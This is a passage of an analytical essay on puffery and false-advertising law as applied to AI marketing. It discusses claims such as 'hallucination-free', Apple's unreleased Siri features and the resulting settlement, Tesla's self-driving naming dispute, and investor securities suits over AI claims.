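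The Division also took Microsoft's statement that its Copilot assistant works "seamlessly" across a user's data to mean that actions across applications need few manual steps. It recommended that Microsoft disclose the important exceptions. A court might well dismiss "seamlessly" as puffery, so a company that relies only on court rulings could still lose before the Division.

Outside software, judges have recently continued to treat some surprisingly definite words as puffery. In April 2026 a federal judge in California held that "instant" tooth whitening was puffery because nobody could say when a result stops being instant. Tushnet, in *mix-and-match ad campaign actionable but “instant whitening” claims were mere puffery*, asks why the seller's alleged claims of clinical proof did not change the result.

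In May a New York judge dismissed a suit over gummies advertised as providing "comprehensive nutrition". The judge reasoned that no reasonable buyer would think a small packet of gummies could replace food, and the packaging listed what they contained. According to Proskauer, a law firm, claims that the gummies filled nutritional gaps for people taking GLP-1 drugs were more concrete. The buyers' challenge to those claims failed because they had not identified the gaps.

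Judges also disagree about whether safety claims are puffery. One treated "higher standard of safety" as puffery for a child's car seat (Tushnet, 2026, *“higher standard of safety” is puffery even as to child car seats*), while another thought "safe" might be a factual claim about an automatic litterbox (*Deadly automatic litterbox might be falsely advertised as “safe”*, 2026).

### Common AI phrases

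These rulings allow some predictions about phrases that are common in AI marketing.

| Phrase | Standing alone | Words that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Most capable model" | Puffery; close to settled | "On graduate-level science questions", or a chart against named rivals, makes it factual |
| "Enterprise-grade" | Arguable; probably puffery to the general public | "With 99.9% uptime" adds a factual claim |
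| "Human-level" | Arguable | "At reviewing leases" makes it factual; "human-level charm" is opinion |
| "Outperforms experts" | Probably factual | "At finding risky clauses" removes most of the doubt |
| "Hallucination-free" | Factual; close to settled | "Fewer hallucinations" is still factual, but easier to prove |

The claim "most capable model" is much like the boast about the most advanced gaming system in the universe. One model may write better code while another gives better legal answers, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

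Whether "enterprise-grade" is puffery depends mainly on the audience. A bakery owner may take it to mean "good", while a corporate technology buyer may expect particular features, such as access controls and a record of who used the system. If a survey showed that many such buyers expected those features, the seller would find it hard to defend the phrase as puffery.

"Human-level" doesn't specify the task or which humans the tool is being compared with. On the packaging of a contract assistant, though, it almost certainly means that the tool reviews contracts as well as a person does, and the Temu ruling would support that reading. The maker of a general chatbot would have a better puffery defence, because the phrase could refer to conversation, reasoning, knowledge or many other things.

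A buyer who reads "outperforms experts" will probably assume someone compared the system with experts. The maker could argue that the phrase is too vague because it names no task, but that argument is weak if the product performs only one.

A hallucination is a falsehood that a model makes up, so "hallucination-free" means a rate of zero, and a single example disproves it. The maker's best defence would be that nobody believes the phrase, just as nobody believes that gummies provide "comprehensive nutrition". This might work against an AI engineer, but it should fail against most other buyers. They know that gummies can't replace meals, but they have no similar way of knowing whether a new product has solved a technical problem.

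The single words are less predictable. "Intelligent" is closest to pure opinion. "Accurate" is vague for a chatbot that answers questions on any topic, but much less so for a tool that only flags clauses, since a buyer could count its mistakes. "State of the art" is usually a boast when the audience is the public. AI researchers use it to mean the best reported result on a benchmark, so it can be a factual claim in a technical announcement, though benchmark rankings are often weak evidence of quality.

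### Whether buyers really ignore boasts

The doctrine assumes that reasonable people do not rely on puffery. Tushnet's *On Puffery* objects that courts have no evidence for this, and that once they classify a claim as puffery, they neither require nor allow evidence of how consumers react to it. She writes that in other false-advertising cases, almost any court would grant relief if 25% of consumers were deceived after subtracting the control group's rate.

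Ivan Preston, a leading scholar of puffery, traced the assumption that buyers treat certain claims as meaningless to a historical mistake. As Tushnet summarises his argument, nineteenth-century courts refused to help buyers who could easily have checked a seller's statement, but helped those who could not. Later courts turned this into a rule that buyers give certain claims no weight. Preston thought this rule did not suit mass advertising, where people meet too many complicated claims to investigate them. A small firm choosing an AI system is in much the same position.

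In *The Best Puffery Article Ever*, Hoffman (2006) uses advertising and marketing research to argue that courts systematically underestimate how often people rely on exaggeration. He opens with a student who chose a law school partly because its dean promised "friendly interaction" with professors. After a professor erupted violently and the school dismissed the student for low grades, the student sued for fraud and won before a jury. An appeals court reversed the verdict, calling the promise akin to puffing.

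Companies behave as if puffery works. In 1977 the FTC barred the sugar company C&H from calling its sugar superior without proof. In 1995 C&H persuaded the agency to relax the order because competitors were free to make boasts such as "tastes best". Tushnet points out that C&H would not have needed puffery to compete if buyers ignored it.

Research also suggests that consumers can infer specific factual claims from vague words. When the FTC studied "green" and "eco-friendly", 61% of consumers took such claims to mean that a product contained recycled materials, 53% that it was biodegradable, and 27% that it had no negative environmental impact. The agency therefore advises companies not to use such terms without qualification. Courts take the opposite approach when they call a vague word puffery, because they treat it as making no factual claim.

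Those figures measure what people understood. To study purchases, Michael Thomas, a marketing professor, used more than 219,000 Airbnb listings. Hosts often rewrite a description while the property stays the same, so Thomas could compare bookings before and after a change in wording. He used ChatGPT to sort the claims into puffery and fact and checked its method against court cases. Adding words such as "charming" or "cozy" raised bookings by about 0.2%, roughly as much as adding an objective detail, according to the University of Missouri's *Why ‘charming’ matters* (2026).

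This is good evidence that buyers don't ignore puffery, although the effect is small and hosts may improve other things when they rewrite a listing. It doesn't show that the words deceived anyone, since some of the rooms presumably were charming and Thomas found no sign of regret in guests' reviews. That finding is less reassuring for AI products, because guests can see the room, while users of a contract assistant may never discover the clauses it missed.

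Laboratory experiments suggest the effect depends on the audience and the setting. Alison Jing Xu and Robert Wyer showed people advertisements for products such as beer and cleansing gel that included obscure technical details. People who thought they knew less than the intended customers were more likely to assume the details were useful. But consumers who suspect manipulation may lose trust in the advertiser, Xu explains in the University of Illinois' *Head-scratching ad claims can alienate consumers, study finds*.

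The researchers called these details puffery, although a court might treat many of them as facts. Their result is still relevant to AI marketing, where a newcomer may well assume that an unexplained technical term means something to experts. *When Do Consumers Believe Puffery Claims?* (2014) reported two further experiments, in which puffery generally had weak effects on its own, but the effects varied with the brand's familiarity and how often people saw the claim.

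Evidence that consumers believe a claim can also be hard to interpret. Papa John's own research found that 48% of respondents thought the chain had better ingredients than other national chains. The Fifth Circuit gave this no weight, because people might have formed that opinion by eating the pizza. A survey with a control group could have distinguished the effect of the advertising from that of eating the pizza.

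### The case for keeping the doctrine

Defenders of puffery usually reply with practical arguments. The Fifth Circuit warned in an earlier case that if courts treated every advertiser's statement as fact, "the advertising industry would have to be liquidated in short order". The Association of National Advertisers argues in *Use of Puffery in Advertising* that puffery promotes competition and that restricting it would significantly hinder advertisers' free speech.

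This reply is a good reason to keep trivial disputes out of court, but it doesn't show that buyers ignore boasts. Tushnet would therefore keep the doctrine but change its justification. Courts would reject a lawsuit over a boast if they had no workable way to judge whether the boast was true, even if it demonstrably increased sales. Exaggeration alone would no longer excuse a claim. If an insurer promised to save drivers a million dollars, a court would ask whether many people took this to mean substantial savings, and whether that impression was false.

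Hoffman would go further and shift part of the burden of proof to the seller. He expects this to reduce puffing claims and give courts better evidence about the rest. It would also expose small companies to the cost of defending harmless slogans, which the doctrine's supporters fear.

Tushnet's version seems to fit AI better. Courts would still treat "the smartest assistant ever" as puffery because no judge could sensibly decide whether it was true. But the maker of a "hallucination-free" assistant could no longer defend itself by arguing that the promise was too good to believe, since a court can check whether the assistant makes things up.

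## Features advertised before they exist

AI companies often sell a product while still building some of its features, which makes claims about those features harder to classify. Suppose the maker of the contract assistant is working on an update that will let it read handwritten leases.

"We expect the assistant to read handwritten leases by spring" is a forecast. It can turn out wrong without having misled anyone, if the maker believed it and had good reason to. If the maker's engineers had already reported that the work would take two years, the forecast was deceptive when it was made.

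"Subscribe now and get handwriting support in the spring update" is a promise. If the update never comes, subscribers may be able to sue for breach of contract, as Mrs Carlill did.

The claim that a product "reads handwritten leases" describes what the product can do now. If the maker publishes the claim before releasing that feature, the claim is false when published, and releasing the feature later does not change that.

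Marketing departments often describe upcoming features in the present tense, so a forecast reads like a description of the current product. Video demonstrations make this worse because footage of a planned feature can look the same as footage of a finished one. Viewers who watch an AI assistant mark up a handwritten lease will assume it can already do so unless the maker tells them otherwise.

### Apple's enhanced Siri

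In June 2024 Apple presented Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices. They included a new version of the voice assistant Siri that would understand what was on the screen, draw on the user's personal information and carry out tasks across several apps. The iPhone 16 went on sale that September, and much of its advertising featured the new Siri. PhoneArena's *This is how much eligible U.S. iPhone users might receive* describes one commercial, "More Personal Siri", in which the actor Bella Ramsey sees someone waving at an event and uses Siri to remember his name.

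None of the Apple Intelligence software was on the phones at launch. Apple released it in stages:

| Feature | When it reached users |
|---|---|
| First Apple Intelligence features | October 28, 2024 |
| Image tools and access to ChatGPT through Siri | December 11, 2024 |
| Priority Notifications, which puts important alerts first | March 31, 2025 |
| The new Siri | June 2026, in a test version of iOS 27 |

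In March 2025 Apple announced that the new Siri would take longer than planned. The commercial disappeared from YouTube the same month.

The National Advertising Division reviewed Apple's advertising on its own initiative. Its decision, *Apple Intelligence* (2025), concerned a web page with "Available Now" at the top and descriptions of the features underneath. The Division found that the page gave readers the impression that all the listed features came with the iPhone 16 at launch.

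Apple pointed to a footnote, which led to a small notice at the bottom of the page stating that some features would arrive "in the coming months". It also cited its press releases and a technical support page. The Division replied that these disclosures were neither conspicuous nor close to the claims, and that they contradicted the headline. It said any limit on availability had to be part of the main claim.

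Apple had released every disputed feature except the new Siri by the time the Division closed the case on April 10, 2025. Priority Notifications had arrived only ten days earlier. The Division still ruled against Apple on the released features because a seller needs support for a claim when first making it. Apple disagreed but removed "available now", according to MacRumors' *Apple Complies With Recommendation to Remove 'Available Now' From Apple Intelligence Page* (2025).

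The Division accepted a revised page for the new Siri, on which Apple had added in bold type under each description that the feature was in development and would come with a future software update. This corrects the false impression that the features already work, but it doesn't tell buyers when they will arrive. PhoneArena's *Certain iPhone owners are one step closer to receiving their share* reports that a test version was released in June 2026, so someone who bought an iPhone after reading the page in April 2025 had to wait 14 months even for that.

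The Division did not rule on the commercial, because Apple agreed to withdraw it permanently. The Supreme Court's reasoning about the shaving cream and the fake sandpaper would probably have counted against Apple.

### The settlement with iPhone buyers

Buyers also sued Apple in *Landsheft v. Apple Inc.*, a federal class action in California, alleging that it had sold them phones by advertising features that did not exist. The law firm Loeb & Loeb calls it "a case about timing". In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle. The settlement covers every iPhone 16 model, the iPhone 15 Pro and the iPhone 15 Pro Max bought in the United States between June 10, 2024 and March 29, 2025, roughly 37 million devices according to Loeb & Loeb.

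Buyers who file a claim in Apple's $250 million settlement can expect $25 per device, and possibly up to $95 if few others file. Mealey's *Judge Grants Preliminary OK To $250M Settlement For Apple's Misleading AI Claims* (2026) estimates the lawyers' fees at $70 million, which would leave about $180 million before other costs. That is enough to pay $25 on about 7.2 million devices, or one in five of those eligible. If owners filed claims for every eligible device, they would get less than $5 for each.

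On July 17, 2026, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the class action settlement preliminary approval (*Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Five of the plaintiffs had objected that some buyers' claims were worth far more than others'. The judge disagreed, reasoning that the new Siri had the same underlying value on every eligible device.

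The settlement is not yet final. Buyers have until December 21, 2026 to file claims, according to CBS News' *Apple settlement offers eligible iPhone owners up to $95*, but the judge will not hold the final approval hearing until September 29, 2027. Apple cannot start paying claims before then.

Apple admits no wrongdoing. It told 9to5Mac that it settled to "stay focused on doing what we do best".

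Because the case settled, no court has ruled on whether Apple's June 2024 presentation was an honest forecast, whether the commercial was deceptive or whether the footnote was enough. The judge wrote that preliminary approval is not a finding of liability, and the order bars anyone from using the settlement as evidence that Apple broke the law, so another company's customers cannot cite *Landsheft* as proof that advertising an unfinished feature is illegal.

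The settlement amount is also a poor guide to how strong the buyers' case was. Apple agreed to pay about $6.75 per covered device, and a company might pay that much just to avoid years of litigation. Apple's shareholders have sued separately, under the different rules for statements to investors.

### Tesla's licences

The most detailed official ruling on advertising unfinished AI features came from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers in the state. The DMV accused Tesla of misleading the public by calling its driver-assistance software "Autopilot", a name it has used since 2014, and "Full Self-Driving", which it has used since 2016. The software can steer, brake and change lanes, but a person has to supervise it. The DMV also objected to a statement on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make trips with "no action required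 by the person in the driver's seat".

After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge concluded that Tesla had broken state law. The California DMV adopted those findings on December 16, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, an article sharply critical of Tesla, quotes a judge's ruling that the name "Full Self-Driving" is "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge did not consider "Autopilot" plainly false, but thought a reasonable person could take it to mean that the driver need not pay constant attention.

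Tesla's main defence was that it had described what its cars would do in the future. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports Tesla's argument that "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after software updates. The judge rejected a similar argument about the website statement because Tesla had written it in the present tense. This seems right, because a buyer who reads that a system "is designed" to need no action from the driver has no reason to think the system is unfinished.

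Tesla also argued that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" literally, which is close to a puffery defence. This is hard to reconcile with its argument about software updates. If Tesla used the name to describe what the cars would eventually do, it presumably meant buyers to believe it.

Tesla also defended itself by pointing to its disclosures, which told drivers that they had to supervise the software. But these were little help, because "active supervision" contradicts "no action required".

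According to WardsAuto's *Tesla faces sales pause in California amid autonomous probe*, Tesla also argued that California had implicitly approved the names by tolerating them for years, and that an order to drop them would violate the company's right to free speech. California's delay in objecting might be a reason for a lighter penalty, but it doesn't change how buyers understood the names. The free-speech argument works only if the names aren't misleading, because the US Constitution does not protect misleading commercial advertising.

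Tesla's stronger objection was to the evidence. After the decision it wrote on X that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem", according to KTVU's *Tesla faces possible sales ban in California over 'misleading' Autopilot marketing*, but the judge did have surveys. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that in a poll by Tesla's own expert, about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names. That is well above the 10% or 15% that troubled the court in the Firestone case, although a buyer who is "partly confused" may not believe that the car drives itself.

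The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The California DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided any suspension, according to the department's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

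On February 13, 2026, four days before the department announced this, Tesla sued to overturn the finding. It argues that the department never proved that consumers were confused about whether the cars needed a human at the wheel. The suit appears undecided.

The new American name still begins with "Full Self-Driving" and adds a qualifier in brackets. California accepted this, but German authorities called the "Full Self-Driving" name misleading, and in October 2026 Tesla renamed the software "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). The European name is safer because it describes what the software does now and needs no qualifier.

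### Tesla's customers in court

Tesla buyers in California have also sued, over chief executive Elon Musk's forecast that a Tesla would drive itself across the country within the following year, and over the company's October 2016 claim that its new cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving.

The hardware claim is harder to classify than the forecast. It is in the present tense and describes parts already in the car, but nobody could fully test it until software existed that could drive the car without supervision. Tesla could have had good reasons to expect the hardware to be sufficient, but it could hardly have known. A buyer who read the claim would probably have thought only the software was missing.

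Buyers can wait for late software, but if the hardware is inadequate, no software update will help, and they have paid for something the car may never do. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026), a related complaint from June, puts the price of the self-driving package at up to $15,000. Tesla denies the buyers' claims.

In August 2025 federal judge Rita Lin allowed buyers to sue as a group over the hardware claim. She reasoned that people could order the package directly from Tesla's website and that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars would have read the description there. She limited the group to periods when the claim was on the site (Tushnet, 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*). She did not find that buyers as a group had seen the cross-country forecast.

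On October 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the judge's order allowing Tesla buyers to sue as a class. It held that the buyers could not show everyone in the class had seen the hardware claim, and that what each person saw raised too many individual questions. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the ruling did not address whether the claim was false and that the case continues. The buyers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

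If the ruling stands, it could protect many sellers of AI software in practice. A customer who pays $30 a month for a contract assistant almost certainly won't sue alone, though one who paid $15,000 might. The assistant's seller may also describe it differently on its website, in emails and in sales calls, which makes it hard to prove that all customers saw the same claim. Apple might have raised the same objection had it not settled five months earlier. The judge in *Landsheft* approved a nationwide group only for the settlement.

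As a regulator, the California department based its case on what Tesla had published and did not have to show which customers had read it. Tesla's shareholders had less success than the department. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their suit in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025).

### A test for unfinished features

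These disputes suggest that before advertising a feature, a seller should establish what will work on the day the advertisement runs, for whom it will work, and what the advertisement tells buyers about the rest.

The seller should test the feature on the version customers can get and keep a dated record of the result. Engineers often have a newer version that does more, and a demonstration recorded on it shows a product that nobody can buy.

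A feature can also work well for some customers and be useless to others. In South Korea, only the roughly 20% of registered Teslas that were built in the United States can legally use Full Self-Driving. The rest came from China. Kalmowitz (2026), in *Tesla Allegedly Misled Thousands Of South Korean Customers About 'Full Self-Driving'*, reports an allegation that Tesla misled thousands of customers there. At first, Apple Intelligence worked only on certain devices and only in English. For the contract assistant, the relevant limits might be the customer's language, country or subscription plan.

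What buyers need to know about the rest depends on why the feature is missing. The maker of the contract assistant could describe its handwriting update in several ways:

| Situation on the day | Wording likely to mislead | Wording that fits the facts |
|---|---|---|
| The feature works only on the engineers' computers | "Reads handwritten leases" | "In development. Does not yet read handwriting" |
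| Fifty trial customers have it | "Handwriting support available now" | "On trial with fifty customers. Not yet on general sale" |
| The maker has a realistic schedule | "Now with handwriting support" | "We expect to add handwriting support in April" |
| The update may need a better scanner than the one the maker sells | "Your scanner is ready for handwriting" | "We do not yet know whether this scanner will support handwriting" |

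If the price includes the missing feature, the maker should also tell buyers what happens if it never arrives. A refund offer would let them decide how much of that risk to take. Without one, a customer who wants the assistant mainly for handwritten leases would do better to wait for the update.

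## Claims made to investors

On December 2, 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by Tesla's investors over its driver-assistance technology. Two weeks later, the California DMV adopted findings that Tesla had misled car buyers about the same technology. The two cases concerned different statements, and investors also have to prove much more than a consumer regulator does.

### What investors have to prove

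Most investor suits over AI claims rely on section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5. Investors must identify a materially misleading statement and show that it caused their loss, usually by pointing to a fall in the share price when the truth came out. They must also show scienter, meaning that the speaker intended to deceive or was deliberately reckless, so an honest mistake or ordinary carelessness is not enough.

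The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made these suits harder to bring. Investors must put specific facts in their complaint that support a "strong inference" of scienter. The judge weighs that inference against innocent explanations, and the case continues only if a reasonable person would find it at least as likely. The Act also generally stops investors from demanding the company's documents until the judge has ruled on a motion to dismiss. Until then, they have to rely on public information and what former employees tell them.

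A company can therefore avoid liability for a false statement. In January 2026 a federal judge in Texas agreed that investors in the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike had adequately alleged that two of its statements were false or misleading, but he dismissed the suit because they had not shown scienter, according to A&O Shearman's *Western District Of Texas Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action Against Cybersecurity Company*.

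Suppose the maker of the contract assistant sells shares to the public, and its chief executive tells investors that the product "finds 95% of risky clauses". If the same figure appeared in an advertisement, the FTC could win a case by showing that nobody had measured it. To sue, investors would need facts suggesting that the true rate was lower and that the chief executive knew this or recklessly ignored it. They might argue that quoting an unmeasured figure was reckless, but they would first have to find out that the company had never run a test.

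The 1995 Act's safe harbour gives forecasts extra protection. A company is not liable to private investors for a forward-looking statement if it identifies the statement as a forecast and attaches meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. If it gives no such warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. The Ninth Circuit held in 2010 that adequate warnings protect a company even if the speaker knew the forecast was false.

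If the contract assistant's maker forecasts handwriting support by spring while its engineers expect to need two years, it deceives its customers but might still escape liability to its investors for the same forecast. The safe harbour for forecasts does not cover descriptions of what a product does now, statements made in an initial public offering, or cases brought by the SEC.

Opinions are hard to challenge, but under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*, an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker does not hold it or leaves out facts about its basis that investors would expect to hear. A company that says "We believe our assistant finds 95% of risky clauses" could therefore mislead investors if it has not tested the assistant, because many would assume that it had.

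Investors who buy a widely traded share usually don't have to prove that each of them read the company's public statements, because courts usually presume that the share's price reflects those statements. This gives them an advantage over consumers such as Tesla's customers, who lost their class action status because they could not show that they had all seen the same claim.

### The investor who discounts optimism

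Courts assume that investors expect optimism from executives and give it little weight. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit declined to hold the maker of Invisalign dental aligners liable for calling China a "great growth market", although investors said the company's growth there had slowed.

In *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud*, the economic consultant Polek (2026) questions this assumption for AI. She cites research by Anup Basnet and colleagues, who found that share prices rose unusually when companies first made substantive AI disclosures in their annual reports. This is weak evidence against the puffery rule, because investors who respond to substantive disclosures may still ignore slogans. Polek suggests asking whether a rational investor would use the statement to update a valuation of the company.

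*In re Upstart Holdings* shows how a judge separates puffery from deception. Upstart runs an online lending platform that uses an AI model to assess borrowers. Its business suffered when pandemic stimulus payments ended and interest rates rose, and investors sued in 2022, alleging that it had misled them about the model. On September 29, 2023, Judge Algenon Marbley of the federal court in southern Ohio let part of the case proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lending Platform Upstart Loses Bid to Escape Investors’ AI Suit* (2023).

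Upstart called its model a "fairly magical thing". Bloomberg Law's *Overpromising Gen AI’s Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025) reports that the judge found such statements "loosely optimistic" and impossible to verify objectively.

He treated Upstart's claim of a "significant advantage" over "traditional FICO-based models" differently. FICO scores are the standard American credit scores, so the claim named a rival method. Upstart had also said its model could approve more loans at lower rates than traditional systems (Mealey's, 2023). An analyst could test that by giving both models the same applicants and comparing approvals, interest rates and defaults.

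The judge also allowed a challenge to the statement that the model could "respond very dynamically" to economic changes. This statement is closer to puffery, since "very dynamically" doesn't specify a speed. But rising interest rates were a specific economic change, and the model's records should show whether it assessed borrowers differently in response.

The ruling only allowed the investors to try to prove these claims false. Upstart asked the judge to reconsider, and he refused. In April 2026, another shareholder sued after an updated version of the model produced disappointing results, according to The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026).

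### Why Tesla's investors lost

The investors in *Lamontagne v. Tesla* challenged statements that Tesla and Elon Musk made between 2019 and 2023. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in September 2024. *The rise of 'AI-washing' claims in securities class actions* (Jacobsen and Liu, 2026) describes how the judge sorted Tesla's phrases. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit gave its own reasons in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025).

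| Statement | Why the challenge failed |
|---|---|
| The technology is "superhuman" | The trial judge considered it vague corporate optimism |
| Safety "bears out in the statistics" | The trial judge did not excuse this as puffery, but the appeal court held that the investors had not shown Tesla's safety statements to be false |
| The technology is "capable of zero intervention drives" | Musk also said that he still had to intervene, so he had not claimed that the car could always drive itself |
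| Projected dates for full self-driving | The trial judge treated launch dates as forecasts; the appeal court found that at least four of eight statements were opinions, and that the investors had not shown that Musk disbelieved them |

"Superhuman" is the most debatable entry. Electrek reports that the investors argued it meant safer than a human, which seems a natural reading when the word describes a driving system. A judge in a consumer case might well have treated it as a verifiable claim.

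Musk's safety statements were claims of fact, but narrower than the investors argued. Tesla had said that its system needed "a fully attentive driver", so the Ninth Circuit understood Musk to be comparing the safety of drivers with and without the technology. Evidence that the software often needed a human to take over could not disprove that comparison, since a flawed system might still help an attentive driver.

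The appeal court also found no strong inference of scienter. The investors pointed to Musk's close involvement in the engineering but could not connect it to any particular fact he had learned. Some of their witnesses, who were former employees, had seen problems first-hand but could only speculate about what Musk knew. Musk had sold many shares, but he did so after the bad news was public, and he needed cash to buy Twitter.

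Tesla had also repeatedly warned investors that the technology was highly complex and might take longer than planned, which helped its defense. Even a general warning about delays can make it harder to argue that an executive meant to deceive anyone about timing.

The Ninth Circuit's decision is not binding precedent. The same panel refused to rehear the case in January 2026, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

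### Claims that former employees can contradict

Investors do better in court when they can describe what was happening inside the company. GigaCloud, an online marketplace for bulky goods, said it used "complex AI software" in its logistics. The investors' complaint, which drew on information from nine former employees who had worked on those systems, described manual calculations and at least 100 IT workers. In January 2025 a federal judge in New York let that claim proceed but dismissed claims based on vaguer praise of the company's technology, calling it "corporate-speak".

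A Connecticut court likewise refused to dismiss claims about a health-data platform that former employees said had never existed, according to Dechert's *Securities and Derivative Litigation*.

Insiders' accounts need to be specific to support a claim that a company misled investors. In the investors' suit against GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, three former employees said its AI fell short, but none identified a feature that underperformed. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) attributes the suit's dismissal in August 2025 partly to GitLab's habit of saying "we believe" and "we think". The investors had also challenged GitLab's statement that it already had 14 AI features available. That statement is hard to describe as puffery, because anyone could count the features. The lack of evidence that it was false is a much better reason than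 puffery for rejecting the challenge.

General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, Cruise, faced a similar suit in Michigan. Investors challenged the claim that its cars were "safer than a human driver", which, like Upstart's, could be tested. In March 2025 the judge dismissed that challenge because the complaint described erratic driving by the cars but did not compare it with how people drive.

The same judge dismissed challenges to "fully driverless" but let investors challenge the statement that Cruise's cars had reached "Level 4 autonomy", an engineering standard. Pao and colleagues conclude that technical language is riskier than plain English, because judges feel less able to evaluate it early in a case. *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (Law360, 2025), by lawyers at Alston & Bird, gives another explanation: Cruise had said that "fully driverless" meant only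 that nobody sat behind the wheel, and had disclosed that remote operators assisted the cars.

The second explanation fits the rest of the ruling better. Cruise's chief executive had also said, in plain English, that the cars ran with "the human out of the loop". The judge allowed that claim to proceed because investors could take it to mean that no human was involved at all.

### A lender who could question the founders

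Kevin Kulak's case was easier to prove because he sued for fraud under Delaware law and so did not have to satisfy the 1995 Act. He reached the stage of questioning the founders under oath.

In 2020 the siblings Itzik and Keren-Or On were raising money for Movado PT Technologies, whose only product was a phone app for people with muscle and joint problems. Their June 2020 investor presentation described a "fully autonomous exercise coach" and said the app was visually monitoring users' posture and movements. Kulak lent the company $100,000 that September and $150,000 in November. The founders shut the company down in March 2022 and never repaid him.

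Keren-Or On, who had prepared the presentation, admitted in testimony that there had been no working product. She called the autonomous platform a "vision". Her brother said he was "not a technical person" and repeatedly invoked his right against self-incrimination when asked whether the technology worked.

On April 24, 2026, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick (2026) ruled for Kulak on his fraud claim without a trial in *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak (“Itzik”) On, et al*. Keren-Or On knew the statements were false. The judge held that her brother had at least been reckless, because a reasonable person would find out whether the technology worked before asking investors for millions of dollars.

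The founders argued that their statements were forward-looking. McCormick rejected this because the founders had written in the present tense and had not described the app as a work in progress. She also thought Kulak's trust was more reasonable because they had told him that the company had signed a customer covering 18 million Mexican employees and that its product was the "only" one of its kind.

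McCormick found false statements of present fact and never discussed puffery, though Bloomberg Government reads the decision as a signal that Delaware courts will not always excuse AI washing as puffery. The phrase "fully autonomous exercise coach" would have been hard to defend as a boast anyway, because whether an app coaches people without human help is a question of fact.

The ruling is weak support for any broader conclusion, because the founders were representing themselves by then, one had admitted the key facts, and they offered no evidence against Kulak's account of why he had lent the money. McCormick also declined to decide without a trial whether the founders had breached their duties to the company's shareholders.

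### How often these suits fail

Lawyers at Alston & Bird examined AI-related class actions filed between January 2023 and June 2025 and found nine rulings on motions to dismiss. Judges granted all nine motions at least in part.

The dismissals "in part" include the Cruise and GigaCloud cases, in which investors kept some of their claims. The consulting firm NERA counts such partial dismissals as denials. According to Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends in 2025* (2026), NERA found that judges granted 62% of the motions to dismiss they decided in securities class actions generally. By that measure, companies won at most seven of the nine AI rulings, when the general rate would predict five or six. The Alston & Bird lawyers conclude only that AI cases were no more likely than average to survive.

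Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Securities Suits Will Surge With Market Enthusiasm* argues the opposite, that courts dismiss AI suits less often than other suits. Nine rulings are too few to settle the disagreement. The answer also depends on which suits count as AI-related. Charles River Associates (2026) found that investors often allege something other than AI washing. Reddit's investors, for example, say the company hid how much Google's AI summaries were reducing its traffic.

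Companies have won at least two more dismissals in 2026. In March a federal judge in Maryland permanently dismissed a suit over the AI learning company iLearning, partly because the investors lacked standing, according to Cole Schotz's *Victory in United States District Court for the District of Maryland*, an announcement by defence lawyers. In April a New Jersey judge dismissed claims about a data engineering company's AI capabilities (Mealey's, 2026). The company appears to be Innodata, whose investors had called its AI platform "rudimentary software". The judge found that the investor had not adequately alleged that the statements were false, were made with scienter or caused a loss.

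Investors filed seven AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, when such cases made up about 8% of all securities class actions, according to Secretariat's *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026). In the first half of 2026, these cases were still a modest share of filings but accounted for a disproportionate share of the losses investors alleged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Stock Drops, AI Shape Trends in 2026 Investor Class Actions* (2026).

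The Apple shareholders' case may produce the most important ruling yet. South Korea's National Pension Service leads the suit, which is separate from Apple's $250 million settlement with iPhone buyers. According to *Apple, Inc*, a page by the shareholders' lawyers, Kessler Topaz, the shareholders allege in a complaint filed in January 2026 that Apple barely had a working prototype of the new Siri when it announced the features in June 2024, and that its demonstrations were video mock-ups. The suit also covers Apple's statements about its App Store.

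Apple replies that nothing shows it knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer than expected, 9to5Mac reports. This argument about scienter may work for the release date, which was a forecast, but it is less persuasive for the demonstrations. If viewers reasonably took them as footage of working software, Apple was making a claim about the present, and its engineers would have known whether the software existed. Both sides have finished their written arguments on Apple's motion to dismiss, but the judge does not appear to have ruled.

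### Cases brought by the SEC and prosecutors

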